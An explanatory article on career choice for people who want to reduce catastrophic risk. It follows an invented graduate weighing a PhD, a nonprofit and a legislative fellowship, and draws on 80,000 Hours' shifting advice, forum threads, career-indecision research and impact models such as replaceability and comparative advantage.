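# Choosing between study, founding organisations and advocacy as a way to reduce catastrophic risk

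## The decision, the options and who gives advice

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or disempowers a large share of humanity. The most commonly cited sources are advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Existential risk is a narrower category, the chance of an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who want to spend their careers reducing these risks can do so in several ways, and those in their twenties usually have to choose one before they know much about any of them.

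The worry about AI is partly that systems with their own goals could take control away from people, and partly that a small group could use AI to seize power or build a weapon. An engineered pandemic would start from a pathogen that someone had altered or built, and that then escaped or was deliberately released. *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, the best-known career adviser in this field, lists nuclear war among "risk factors", problems that are very unlikely to end humanity by themselves but make other disasters more likely. Someone who cares about preventing hundreds of millions of deaths, and not only extinction, has no reason to rank nuclear war lower because of this.

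Ruth, an invented example, is 23 and has a degree in computer science. She has three offers for autumn 2027. The first is a funded PhD place in machine learning, which would take about five years. The second is from a friend who wants her to co-found a nonprofit that would test whether AI models help people make dangerous pathogens. A donor has promised the first year's money. The third is a one-year legislative fellowship on the staff of a committee that handles technology. Ruth thinks AI is probably the largest catastrophic risk, and she has not yet asked whether she could defer any of the offers.

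Most of the advice she will find comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find the ways of doing the most good, and from the rationalists, an overlapping online community interested in reasoning well.

### What the work is like

A doctoral student in machine learning spends the first year or so on courses, reading and perhaps teaching. After that she spends most of the week running experiments, many of which fail, and writing up the ones that succeed. She meets her supervisor regularly, but nobody checks her work day to day. 80,000 Hours recommends graduate study partly for the expertise and partly because many research and government jobs more or less require the degree, though it warns that academia is intensely competitive.

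A research job involves similar work, but with a manager and a proper salary. The employer might be a nonprofit, a government institute or an AI company. It usually sets the question and wants an answer within months. Some newcomers start with a research fellowship, a funded placement of weeks or months in which they do research under a mentor.

Founders do rather little of the work they founded the organisation to do, at least at first. Ruth would spend her week at the nonprofit applying for grants, registering the charity, finding out what tests AI companies and biosecurity officials would use, and arguing with her friend about what to drop. 80,000 Hours thinks founding an organisation that fills a gap can do more good than joining an existing one, but that it is much riskier.

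Policy work is research, drafting or staff work that helps governments decide. On the committee, Ruth would summarise bills, prepare questions for hearings, attend meetings with lobbyists and write two-page memos within hours on subjects new to her. An analyst at a think tank has more time to write, but then has to get an official to read the work.

Advocacy is an organised effort to get specific decision makers to act, through lobbying, coalitions, campaigns or public persuasion. Advocates call legislators' staff, get several organisations to agree on joint letters, and work with journalists and volunteers. Advocacy is close to policy work, but advocates already have a particular decision in mind when they start. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that public pressure on AI could matter more than anything the companies do. Wiblin writes that most Americans, Europeans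 and Australians already believe AI is moving at a dangerous pace but don't yet treat the issue as extremely important, and that politicians fear being blamed for a disaster after ignoring warnings.

An older option, earning to give, involves none of these jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* defines it as taking a job that pays more than a person would otherwise earn and donating much of the extra to people who work on the problem directly. If a trading firm would pay Ruth several times a researcher's salary, she might fund two researchers and still live comfortably.

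### The vocabulary of the advice

Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that help a person achieve more later. The PhD would give Ruth a credential that employers everywhere recognise. The fellowship would give her contacts and knowledge of procedure. A failed nonprofit would leave her with experience that only some employers value.

Personal fit is how well she would do in a job compared with others who might do it. It covers temperament as well as talent, so a good programmer who hates asking for money may be a poor founder.

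Ruth's counterfactual impact in a job is the difference between what happens if she takes it and what would have happened otherwise. If she turns down the fellowship, the committee will presumably offer it to the next person on its list, so she adds only the difference between her work and that person's. The nonprofit looks better by this measure if it would never exist without her, but much like the fellowship if her friend would find another co-founder.

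Timelines are a person's probabilities for when AI reaches a stated level, and the level matters as much as the date. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reported that some of the forecasters with the best records gave a 10% chance of automated AI research within 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic, an AI company, put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Ruth's PhD would run until about 2032, after both dates. Todd sets out three scenarios, ranging from a few years to a plateau of decades, and does not conclude that everyone should plan for the earliest date. A senior official has influence now and a new graduate mostly does not, so they can reasonably plan for different dates.

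### How the advice changed

Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011, according to EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, and called it High Impact Careers for about the first year. The current name refers to the number of working hours in a career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

In 80,000 Hours' *Introduction*, Todd describes a choice similar to Ruth's. At 21, Todd had landed a job in investment management, had tried climate physics and was unsure about spending years in low-paid academic posts. At a lunchtime seminar, the philosopher Toby Ord showed that the most cost-effective health programmes save hundreds of times more lives per pound than others. Todd then considered working in finance and donating, since someone who gave away twice the salary of a charity job could pay for two people to do it. But the UK also spent more than £10 billion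 a year on aid, and a civil servant who got that money spent slightly better might do more good than either the donor or a charity worker. When Todd and MacAskill lectured on these ideas in 2011, five of the thirty or so people present decided to change their plans, and several asked the two speakers to start an organisation.

80,000 Hours became known for earning to give because the idea was simple and controversial, journalists liked it, and the founders led with it. By July 2015 the organisation was trying to change that reputation (80,000 Hours, 2015). It asked four of its staff what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any path, should aim to earn to give in the long term. They answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%, though the post made clear that this was a straw poll of hunches. The post based its case on reports from effective altruist organisations that they were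 shorter of talent than of money. Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars to spend, needed people who could spend it well, and research on AI safety had gone from extreme obscurity to having major donors in a couple of years. The post also admitted that the shortage of talent might be temporary, and its writer regretted the early marketing.

Not everyone agreed with the shift. Hurford, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, suggested a share closer to 50%, if not as high as 80%, partly because the organisations seemed to create so much room for donations per member of staff. The disagreement depended on how much money and how many able people the field had at the time. Both can change within a few years, so this kind of advice goes out of date.

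After 2015, 80,000 Hours favoured research, policy and advocacy, and from 2016 it ranked AI as the most pressing problem. It kept writing about many other topics until spring 2025, when it published *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable thinking as well as people can. The organisation gave three reasons for the shift. AGI might plausibly arrive soon, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms around AGI, so people still had time to shape them. And 80,000 Hours was well placed to send more people into that work, but did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI properly and everything else too.

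In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours wrote of AGI by 2030. Early in 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade". It now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives each period a probability of less than half. The shift is modest, but it matters for somebody whose doctorate would end in 2032.

In practice, the organisation more or less stopped investigating careers outside AI. It kept its old articles online and continued to list other jobs, but with a higher bar. The head of its advising team explained in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, a discussion on the EA Forum, the movement's main website, that applicants for advising who weren't primarily interested in AI would also face a higher bar. Work on pandemics stayed partly in scope because the organisation judged new content by how much it would help AI go better,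 even if the topic seemed to have little to do with AI.

### The dispute over the 2025 focus

The announcement by 80,000 Hours led to a long argument on the same forum. One of the more careful critics, who worked on AI full time, broadly accepted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, but thought the top cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to commit entirely to one. The critic argued that existential risk comes out clearly ahead of animal welfare or global health only for someone who gives great weight to future generations and perhaps accepts gambles on tiny probabilities of enormous value. The critic added that about 30% of effective altruists say they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their own top cause. A member of staff replied that the risks from AI are high enough to come first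 without such gambles, though one may have to care somewhat about people not yet born. The staff member also conceded that the audience might shrink.

Others were more concerned about losing a general adviser than about whether AI was the right cause. An organiser at the University of Chicago said that their introductory course had always ended by sending students to 80,000 Hours, and that this would probably stop. Another commenter said that sending an undecided student there now would feel like "a bit of a bait and switch". A third thought the change was an improvement, because an adviser with strong views about where its advice leads should say so. The change does seem more honest, given that the ranking went back to 2016, but it doesn't help the undecided student. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, replied that the organisation exists to help solve the most pressing problems, not to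 bring people into effective altruism. Yet in a 2024 survey of the movement, which 80,000 Hours cites, 59% of respondents said the organisation was important in getting them involved.

Several people asked why the AI work could not take a new name and leave the old one to a smaller, broad service. Staff said they had considered a separate website, but that building an audience would take time and the matter was urgent. This answer depends heavily on short timelines, because there is plenty of time to build a second website if AGI is twenty years off.

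Staff accepted that their reputation would suffer if AI stalled, and pointed out that a stall would probably be good news for the world. The forum user untanglerfish wanted a public commitment to return to the broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The announcement promised to look for signs that the plan was going wrong but set no thresholds. In *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer found the change potentially justified but was still wary about the lack of transparency and input.

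More distant critics have since raised two objections. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If that is right, five years of training would keep more of its value than the shortest timelines imply. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objects that effective altruists have become too entangled with the companies that build AI, and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Even if Ruth disagrees, this objection is relevant to which employers her advisers recommend. 80,000 Hours itself says that people can accidentally do a lot of harm at AI companies.

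80,000 Hours (2026) still calls itself "cause-neutral". It says that its strategy would change if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem, and that only a few thousand people work on the issue. Its new book, *80,000 Hours* (Penguin, 2026), came out in May and is broader than the strategy. The organisation describes the book as a "cause-agnostic" introduction, and its *Half-year update* mentions two new chapters on AI. By September 2026, the menu of its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI careers first, then eight others, including pandemic prevention, nuclear weapons, founding organisations and earning to give.

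### Other advisers

Someone who wants a second opinion can go to Probably Good, which the brothers Omer and Sella Nevo founded for people who don't fit 80,000 Hours' priorities. It tries to help each person do the most good given their own values and circumstances, and to explain which assumptions make a path look promising. Some readers thought the name sounded unambitious. Omer Nevo defended it because, in his experience of giving advice, clients who don't hear about the uncertainty in the first few minutes are very hard to correct half an hour later. Animal Advocacy Careers covers animal welfare, and some university groups hold their own career conversations. In 2025, 80,000 Hours said there was room for a new adviser on biosecurity or nuclear careers that don't involve AI.

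### What anyone can measure

Five kinds of evidence bear on Ruth's choice: personal accounts, theoretical models, experiments on how people decide and how well employers predict performance, the records of people who took each path, and surveys of employers and applicants. None of them measures how much anyone reduced the risk of catastrophe. If Ruth spends thirty years on pandemic prevention and no engineered pandemic occurs, quite possibly none would have occurred without her work. Nobody can rerun the century to check, and one person's effect on a rare event is far too small to detect in a single history. Researchers therefore measure earlier results, such as whether a person got a job, published a paper or helped to pass a law, and have to argue that these led to a lower risk.

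It is also hard to tell how much career advisers reduce catastrophic risk. 80,000 Hours says that over 3,000 readers have reported changing career because of its advice, but this doesn't show what they would have done without it. For 2024, it counted 578,733 hours of engagement with its material and 1,317 advising calls, which clients rated 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness. Its headhunting service provides the best evidence of what would have happened without its help. From 2023 to mid-2025, it ran 491 searches for employers and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference to the outcome, though there may be others it never heard about. Even those 24 cases show only that a search affected a hire, not whether the new person did the job better than the runner-up would have, or whether the job made a catastrophe any less likely.

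## What newcomers ask and what people say afterwards

Ruth could describe her three offers online and ask strangers which to take. Many people have done this on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. The same few questions recur in posts written years apart, so the threads are good evidence of what confuses newcomers. But they can't show how common each confusion is, because people who are pleased with an offer or have a good tutor to ask have little reason to post.

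### Credentials and causes

Whether a job requires a degree is probably the easiest question to settle, since employers know the answer, but newcomers often ask each other instead. In 2022 a programmer in Montreal with a philosophy degree from Oxford asked the EA Forum how to get into AI safety research. The options were to quit and spend months reproducing papers, to take online courses, or to look for a job closer to the field. A machine learning bootcamp and a local master's programme had both rejected the programmer. The programmer suspected that the research was closer to philosophy than its mathematics made it seem, but wasn't sure, and would have welcomed being told to give up the idea. Commenters suggested a coaching service and an introductory course. One listed six kinds of AI safety career with first steps for each, and said of the PhD route, "I have no idea what I'm talking about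 here." The programmer would probably have got more useful answers by emailing a few people who hire researchers.

A 22-year-old on LessWrong, with some savings and "less than spectacular" technical skills, was choosing between a PhD, start-ups, writing and consulting, among other options. They worried about missing a better option and about watching other people get things done during "an irrelevant PhD". One reply approved of graduate school if it led fairly directly to the work the person wanted, and said it didn't take a super-genius. Another said a PhD was unlikely to be worth the time except for a genius. These replies disagree less than they seem to, because the first was mostly about whether an ordinary bright person could finish a doctorate and the second was about whether that person could do more good elsewhere. A third respondent asked whether the 22-year-old could write software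 or keep accounts, because an employable skill should come first.

It is harder to settle which problem matters most. A British computer science student, about to graduate and applying for jobs and postgraduate courses more or less at random, was choosing between getting a job, starting a company or nonprofit, and doing research. The student thought the choice depended on the problem and asked how to quantify which problems were worst. The fullest reply came from a 19-year-old undergraduate, also deciding whether to do a PhD, who recommended almost anything connected with AI safety, along with writing out one's reasoning and discussing it in person. The undergraduate had not yet tried any of the careers the student listed, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

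Reading can help the student with the factual part of this question, such as how likely an engineered pandemic is. It won't settle how much weight to give people not yet born, which is what critics and staff of 80,000 Hours disagreed about in 2025.

### Starting now and being good enough

In 2025, an undergraduate due to finish a computer science degree in 2028 was considering dropping out, changing subject or donating to AI safety charities. The student's post, *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, cited forecasts that put AGI at around 2030 or sooner, and the student could not finish a PhD before 2031. One reply, from someone near the end of a PhD, strongly discouraged almost anyone from dropping out without an excellent alternative. This person suspected that a degree would become a stronger signal to employers as AI made it harder to tell applicants apart by setting them tasks.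 Another person checked what one of the forecasts was predicting, which the student had not done. Its question would resolve as "yes" once a model passed four specific tests, which is some way short of AI that can do every job.

In July 2024, a 19-year-old computer science student posted *Give me career advice*, which weighed four options. Software engineering would pay enough to donate, but AI might automate it first. Research at a leading AI company would pay very well but, the student thought, make catastrophe more likely. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, fitted the student's values but might not achieve much. Full-time outreach for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI, seemed best if AI was less than ten years off, but the student wrote, "My parents think i'm crazy, I don't make money." Respondents suggested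 combining the degree with internships and looking at technical work that supports regulation. One said that experience in AI would give the student more credibility as an activist.

People can pursue some of these options together. When a master's student in Amsterdam was torn between a PhD and an engineering job, one person pointed out that people can contribute research during a PhD, before they finish it. Another recommended applying to research organisations and doctoral programmes at the same time, and taking a job at an organisation if offered one. Otherwise, the student could use the PhD to build skills and reapply from time to time.

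Newcomers also ask strangers whether they are good enough, which strangers mostly can't judge. In an early LessWrong thread, a final-year student at MIT had a job offer from Google, could probably get one in finance, and was considering graduate school or a start-up. The student cared about existential risk but doubted that there was much to do about it yet. Despite near-perfect grades, the student felt "at least 2 huge leaps down" from the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann, and worried about a poor attention span. One respondent said that a PhD required much less intellectual ability than von Neumann's, but that research consists mostly of thinking about one problem for a long time, so temperament should matter more. Both respondents recommended Google, and neither mentioned existential risk.

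A 22-year-old history graduate from Germany got blunt answers on the EA Forum. The graduate had a place at a medical school in Vienna but had a nagging feeling that AI policy or research would do more good, and was afraid of another long preparation after five "wasted" years. Someone who had worked in global health saw no evidence that the graduate was unusually suited to either path. Another commenter objected that getting into medical school was some evidence. Others asked whether the graduate found medicine or AI interesting, which the post hadn't mentioned. A recently qualified doctor, who had known for years that they didn't plan to practise, warned against going to medical school merely because getting in had been so much work. The least demanding suggestion was to try an internship or a short research project first.

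In 2026 a first-year university student argued that advice about personal fit can be too pessimistic, since people can learn most things if they really try. But this left the student with far too many options. They spoke Chinese, which might be useful for international agreements on AI, but said they had otherwise "barely done anything" that would show what they were good at. More thinking probably won't help at this stage, but spending a term on one project would produce at least some evidence.

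### When advisers disagree

*Every Forum post on EA career choice and job search*, a catalogue from October 2025, mentions a long-running disagreement over whether to build a career around a skill or a cause. *Policy career planning* recommends asking for more advice than feels comfortable, giving more weight to recent advice and not committing too firmly to any of it. That is sensible in a field where the jobs change every year. But newer advice isn't better on every question, and a newcomer still has to decide what to do when two up-to-date advisers disagree.

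*My mistakes on the path to impact* (Melchin, 2020) describes several years of deferring to other effective altruists, and the comments contain a long argument about when deference makes sense. One commenter gave an example. Suppose that a grant to a certain research institute is the best use of money only if AI risk is high and the institute is the best one working on it. The two conditions are independent, and everyone starts at 50% on each. Alice and Bob have seen evidence that raises their probability of high risk to 90%, but they know nothing new about the institute. Carol has seen equally strong evidence that the institute is the best one, but she knows nothing new about the risk. All three multiply 0.9 by 0.5 and report 45%.

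But anyone who combines Alice's evidence with Carol's should arrive at 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Combining Alice's with Bob's can't raise the figure above 50%, no matter how good their evidence about the risk is, because neither knows anything about the institute. So if three advisers each tell Ruth that the legislative fellowship is probably a mistake, she needs to know whether they are all repeating one point about timelines or one of them has worked on a committee.

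Another commenter replied that nobody has time to learn everyone's reasons. The commenter added that people had probably spent hundreds of hours arguing over the value of one research institute without settling it, and that an opinion from someone with good judgement is still evidence, even without the reasons behind it. A third commenter said that if a hundred respectable forecasters put an event at 10% and one person puts it at 33%, that person should lower their estimate somewhat. These positions are compatible, since Ruth can defer to forecasters on when AI will automate research and still decide for herself whether she would enjoy committee work.

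Melchin concluded that both the question she had deferred on ("what should I be doing?") and the authority she had deferred to ("the community") were too vague. She thought she should have split the question up. 80,000 Hours might know which roles in a field are currently promising, and a couple of people in the field could confirm it, but no panel of experts was studying which jobs she would be good at.

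### How much one owes the world

The British computer science student hoped to avoid being "a complete waste of space, oxygen and other natural resources", and wrote about now having to start "earning my place here". The 19-year-old who recommended AI safety also warned that guilt, the feeling of owing something to the world, can lead people to "dark and counterproductive places". Even people with generous plans feel this guilt. A third-year student in the United States with a job lined up at a trading firm felt like a sell-out for considering it, despite perhaps being able to donate over a million dollars within five to ten years.

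These students have to decide for themselves how much they owe, since no fact about careers would settle it, and their decision affects how well they can work. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky warns against a "time to be a hero" attitude to AI and recommends intense but sustainable work. He also suggests that people who can't find a good fit stay out of AI jobs for a while and build skills, which is useful permission for those who believe every month counts.

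Approval from other people adds to the pressure. In *Yadav's Shortform*, Yadav recalls how good it felt, as a student in effective altruism, when people thought the work was cool. At university the movement offered both interesting company and status, so it was easy to let it become a whole identity. Yadav recommends having friends and interests elsewhere. This advice matters more when the people whose approval a student wants are also the student's likely employers.

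### Comparison with ordinary career indecision

Most of this would be familiar to a career counsellor. The standard classification comes from Gati, Krausz and Osipow (1996), in *A Taxonomy of Difficulties in Career Decision Making*. It starts from an ideal decision maker, who knows that a decision is necessary, is willing to make it, and can find the option that best fits their goals by a systematic process. Gati and colleagues count any departure from this ideal as a difficulty, and sort difficulties into ten categories in three groups:

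- Lack of readiness, before the person starts: low motivation, general indecisiveness and dysfunctional beliefs.
- Lack of information: about how to decide, about oneself, about occupations, and about where to find out more.
- Inconsistent information: unreliable information, internal conflicts and external conflicts.

Researchers turned the categories into a questionnaire and gave it to 259 young Israelis at the start of a career decision and to 304 American university students. The questionnaire's ten scales related to each other in much the same way in both samples, and roughly as the theory predicted. Later research has supported the structure in 13 countries.

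The newcomers' questions fit the scheme approximately, though the matching here is a judgement and nobody in the threads took the questionnaire.

| Question | Nearest category |
|---|---|
| Are credentials necessary? | Lack of information about occupations |
| Am I good enough? | Lack of information about oneself |
| Should I learn first or act now? | Lack of information about how to decide |
| What if advisers disagree? | Unreliable information or external conflict |
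| Which problem matters most? | Internal conflict, but a poor fit |
| How much do I owe the world? | Dysfunctional beliefs or internal conflict, but a poor fit |

The last two questions fit the scheme badly because it takes a person's goals as given and matches them to an occupation. Most students choosing between law and teaching don't think they could be mistaken about their goals, but someone choosing whether to work on pandemics or AI could choose the wrong one, since the better choice depends partly on how likely each disaster is. A counsellor might treat the feeling of owing the world a career as a dysfunctional belief, but some newcomers hold it as a considered moral view and would expect an argument against it.

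External conflict can also come from a community as well as from family. *Counseling for Career Decision-Making Difficulties* (Gati and Levin, 2014) describes Jim, a composite case, who likes history and philosophy but whose family wants him to go to medical school. The 19-year-old drawn to PauseAI had parents like Jim's and also a community with strong views about which jobs are worth doing. Newcomers have no standard route to follow either. In *Common points of advice for students*, an adviser on global catastrophic risk (GCR) reports that they most often ask what to study, where to live and which internships to take, and may worry that they are already on the wrong path. The adviser begins by answering that no "pre-GCR" course exists.

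According to Gati and Levin, nine of the ten difficulties are mostly temporary. The exception is general indecisiveness, which comes from pessimism, anxiety or an unsettled sense of identity. People who scored higher on these emotional difficulties had made less progress towards a decision three years later. A person who has read career guides for two years and still can't choose may therefore need help with anxiety more than another guide.

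Having more options can also make the decision harder. In *Too Many Doors, and Too Few*, Cai and Mo (2026) surveyed 1,036 young Chinese adults who were making a career decision, in three rounds four weeks apart. Their difficulties with the decision fell as the number of occupations that seemed realistically open to them rose to about six or seven, then increased beyond that. People with more options expected to regret their choice more, and this accounted statistically for most of the curve. Among people who habitually search for the best possible option instead of stopping at a good one, difficulties started to increase with fewer options. The increase was sensitive to how Cai and Mo analysed the data, and a survey can't prove that extra options caused the difficulties. Still, effective altruism encourages people to look for the option that does the most good, and someone who seriously considered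 all seventeen AI and other careers that 80,000 Hours lists would have far more than six or seven options.

### Looking back

Melchin discovered effective altruism in 2012, a few months before starting a mathematics degree in Germany. As a student, she spent much of her time organising groups and helping decide on grants. She also did two unpaid internships at effective altruist organisations, and stopped trying for good grades because she expected to work at one. Yadav absorbed similar advice about grades and also came to regret it. In about 2014, Melchin also gave up political work because she had gathered that effective altruists thought little of it. Some of her former political colleagues have since done very well.

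After graduating she applied for about seven jobs in a year, all at effective altruist organisations, and got none. She was then unemployed or underemployed for more than two years. By late 2018 she felt burnt out, but she took a part-time job supporting a researcher anyway, without a clear idea of where it would lead. She writes that she was so miserable that she cried every week. The misery more or less ended overnight in January 2020, when she started as a data analyst in the British civil service, and by November she had been promoted to a job managing others.

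Melchin doesn't blame the organisations for all of this. She had heard second-hand that the movement was short of talent and concluded that it would have a job for her. 80,000 Hours' written advice was to keep a backup plan. The encouragement to take risks was meant for graduates with strong credentials and no dependants, but she had dependants and felt that her credentials were weak. Her husband added in the comments that a simplistic idea of replaceability had contributed to her leaving politics. Such reasoning can make almost any job look pointless. Another commenter doubted that such advice did harm on average, since most graduates get guidance only from companies trying to recruit them. That may be right, even though Melchin lost two years.

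She had also thought that finding out what she was good at meant measuring her own skills. But in the civil service she learned how good other analysts were at the same tasks, and found that she was better than many of them at things she had considered weaknesses. This is hard to learn from volunteering or a handful of rejections.

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) is by a former programmer in Canada who may be the Montreal programmer, since their backgrounds are very similar. By early 2023 the writer was burnt out from coding and tired of feeling helpless about AI, and decided to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other. Scholarships paid for a master's degree that many people in Canadian policy had taken. The writer wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, emailed research summaries to a senior official every couple of weeks, and got a government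 internship. The writer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy and got no interviews, although officials and doctoral students had kept saying how well qualified the writer was.

The writer suggests several reasons: there were few such jobs in Canada, the writer had never worked in AI governance, and employers would hire someone to translate between the two groups only if they believed the groups misunderstood each other. The compliments were probably sincere, but the people who gave them weren't hiring. Melchin had a similar experience when the head of an organisation told her that she could work there and she took it literally. After a year of waiting, the writer, a former programmer, no longer had the energy to continue. Even so, the writer doesn't expect to regret the attempt, because it was a relief to be good at something again, and advises readers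 to base their own decisions on a proper survey of people who have tried to switch.

People who switch careers successfully also write about it. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes how someone who had run a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years moved into a full-time job in AI safety within about a year. The former principal is pleased with the result and thinks few people could have guessed it from the CV. The former programmer, whose CV was much more relevant to such a job, did not get one. These two cases don't show that running a school is better preparation, because people tend to write when a story has a clear lesson or a surprising end, and neither writer can know which of their steps made the difference. People who tried the same steps and then went back to their old jobs mostly don't post on the forums.

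Few accounts cover a whole career, because the field is young. *Giving Up on Saving the World* (Worley, 2026) covers twenty-five years. In 2001, at 19, Worley decided to protect the world from superintelligent AI after online conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Worley started a mathematics PhD and dropped out, joined a start-up that failed, moved to a shared house of rationalists in Berkeley in 2013 and took a job at another start-up. Worley worked on AI safety as a "hobby" on nights and weekends. By 2020 Worley was more interested in philosophy than in engineering, and began a book to help other people think clearly about AI, which was finished in 2026. A concussion and a bigger role at work then left little time for anything else.

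Worley now thinks that policy and politics offer the best chance of preventing a catastrophe, and admits to having long avoided both. Worley will keep contacting elected representatives and arguing online, but no longer aims to save the world single-handed, because averting a disaster has nearly always taken many people, as it did with the ozone layer, and has very rarely depended on one. That seems a healthier belief for a 19-year-old to start with than the one Worley had. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that if nothing a person does matters, giving up doesn't matter either, so one might as well keep taking small steps in the right direction. For Nesov, the practical difference is between working on the problem full time and keeping it in the background, where it is harder to stay motivated without a larger organised effort to join.

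## How theory compares paths by expected contribution

Comparing a job with the other jobs the same person could take is more useful than measuring it against saving the world, which almost any single career would fail to do. Worley used the second standard to judge twenty-five years of effort. 80,000 Hours instead compares jobs on four factors, which the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Ben Todd on Choosing a Career and Defining Longtermism* lists as problem, solution, leverage and personal fit.

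### Why the factors multiply

A problem is pressing if extra people working on it would do a lot of good, usually because it is large, neglected and solvable. A solution is effective if it makes a lot of progress for each unit of money or labour. 80,000 Hours' *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?* defines leverage as roughly the value of the resources a person can put towards a solution, including other people's time and money as well as their own work. Personal fit adjusts for how well that person would do the job.

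The factors multiply because each is a rate that applies to the next. Suppose a typical official in some post can move $10 million into pandemic monitoring, each million buys one unit of progress, and each unit prevents five deaths. If Ruth would move twice as much money as the typical official, her contribution is 10 × 1 × 5 × 2, or 100 deaths prevented. Doubling any one of the four numbers doubles the result. 80,000 Hours' *This is your most important decision* gives a similar example, in which doubling three factors makes the impact eight times as large.

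For the same reason, one weak factor can make an otherwise strong option worth little. Ruth might give the nonprofit 10 out of 10 for the problem, 9 for leverage and 9 for fit, but 0 for the solution because no AI company or official would use its tests. Adding the marks gives a respectable-looking 28 out of 40, but multiplying them gives zero, which is right because tests that nobody uses don't prevent pandemics.

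Leverage is probably the least familiar of the four. Greg Lewis, a doctor, worked with 80,000 Hours to estimate that a typical British doctor gives patients several hundred extra years of healthy life over a career, equivalent to saving several lives. That is a lot compared with most jobs, but a doctor can treat only a limited number of people. Lewis moved into health policy research because a better government policy could affect millions.

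80,000 Hours' *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact* argues that people can often find options that differ about tenfold on each factor, so some of their options are probably over 100 times better than others. It concedes that people can rarely improve every factor at once. If Ruth switched to a more pressing problem, she might be worse at the work. Her estimates may also be too rough to rank her options. If her guess at each of the four factors is typically off threefold, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off ninefold, so a tenfold gap between two jobs could easily be noise.

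### Replaceability

The official who moved the $10 million might have had a rival for the post who would have moved nearly as much. 80,000 Hours used to emphasise this point heavily. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* restates the original argument with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The hospital would probably have hired someone else otherwise, so the surgeon's counterfactual impact is smaller than 100 lives. Counterfactual impact can even be negative. In its *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a bystander pushes past the paramedics and revives an injured person but damages their spine, when the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery.

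The 2015 post keeps the basic argument but rejects the stronger conclusion, drawn by some readers, that a person's direct work hardly matters. An employer that loses its first choice may hire nobody at that salary, or may have to accept someone much worse. Even if Ruth's true impact is only half of a large apparent impact, it is still large. The writer apologised for sometimes presenting a misleadingly simple version of the argument and for correcting it too slowly, since this may have put people off jobs at useful organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

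What the runner-up does next also matters. Suppose Ruth's year on the committee would do 10 units of good and the runner-up's 8. If Ruth accepts the fellowship, the runner-up will go elsewhere and do, say, 5 units of good that nobody else would have done, so together they produce 15. If she declines, they produce 8 plus whatever Ruth does instead, so she should accept unless her alternative is worth more than 7. On the simple view, which leaves out the runner-up's 5 units, she should decline for anything worth more than 2. Ruth can't observe how much good the runner-up would do elsewhere, but she can ask the committee how close the decision was and whether it would leave the place empty if she declined.

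### Comparative advantage

Once Ruth considers the runner-up's plans, she is partly choosing how a group should divide the available jobs. Her comparative advantage is the job in which she is most useful relative to the others who could fill it, which may not be the job she does best. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains the idea with two people, Carlie and Dave, and two roles. The numbers are units of impact.

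| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, they should both do it, for a total of 11. Now suppose each role needs one person, and a second would add nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, the total is 8. With the roles swapped, it is 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and better at outreach. Moving Dave from outreach to research loses 3 units (4 − 1), while moving Carlie would lose 5 (7 − 2).

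Dividing roles this way depends on people responding to each other. If Dave insists on outreach, Carlie would add nothing by joining him and should do research after all. The approach works best when two people know each other and are considering the same two roles. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and someone called Matt each considered running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, which made the division fairly clear, although Todd might have done more good by earning if Matt's options were ignored.

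Most applicants don't know who else is applying. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a forum post from an employer's point of view, describes people who decline to apply because they are the best in the world at optimising their current company's obscure database, without considering how much that work is needed. A mediocre graphic designer at the right organisation might do more good. The post concludes that the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them, and that they should apply and let the employer compare candidates. One software engineer commented that they had had little luck with engineering jobs in effective altruism but kept winning small prizes in its writing contests, which may suggest that writing suits them better.

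*Comparative advantage in the talent market* says that people are also inconsistent about whom they compare themselves with. Ruth may be an excellent programmer among graduates but an ordinary one among applicants for AI safety jobs. The second comparison is the relevant one if one of those applicants would otherwise take the job. The post also points out that someone who has no dependants and can live frugally has a relative advantage in badly paid work, whatever their talents.

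### How much people differ

People in effective altruism commonly claim that contributions are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that a few people account for a large share of the total. If instead everyone in a job achieved about the same, Ruth could mostly ignore personal fit and choose a path by the problem it addresses.

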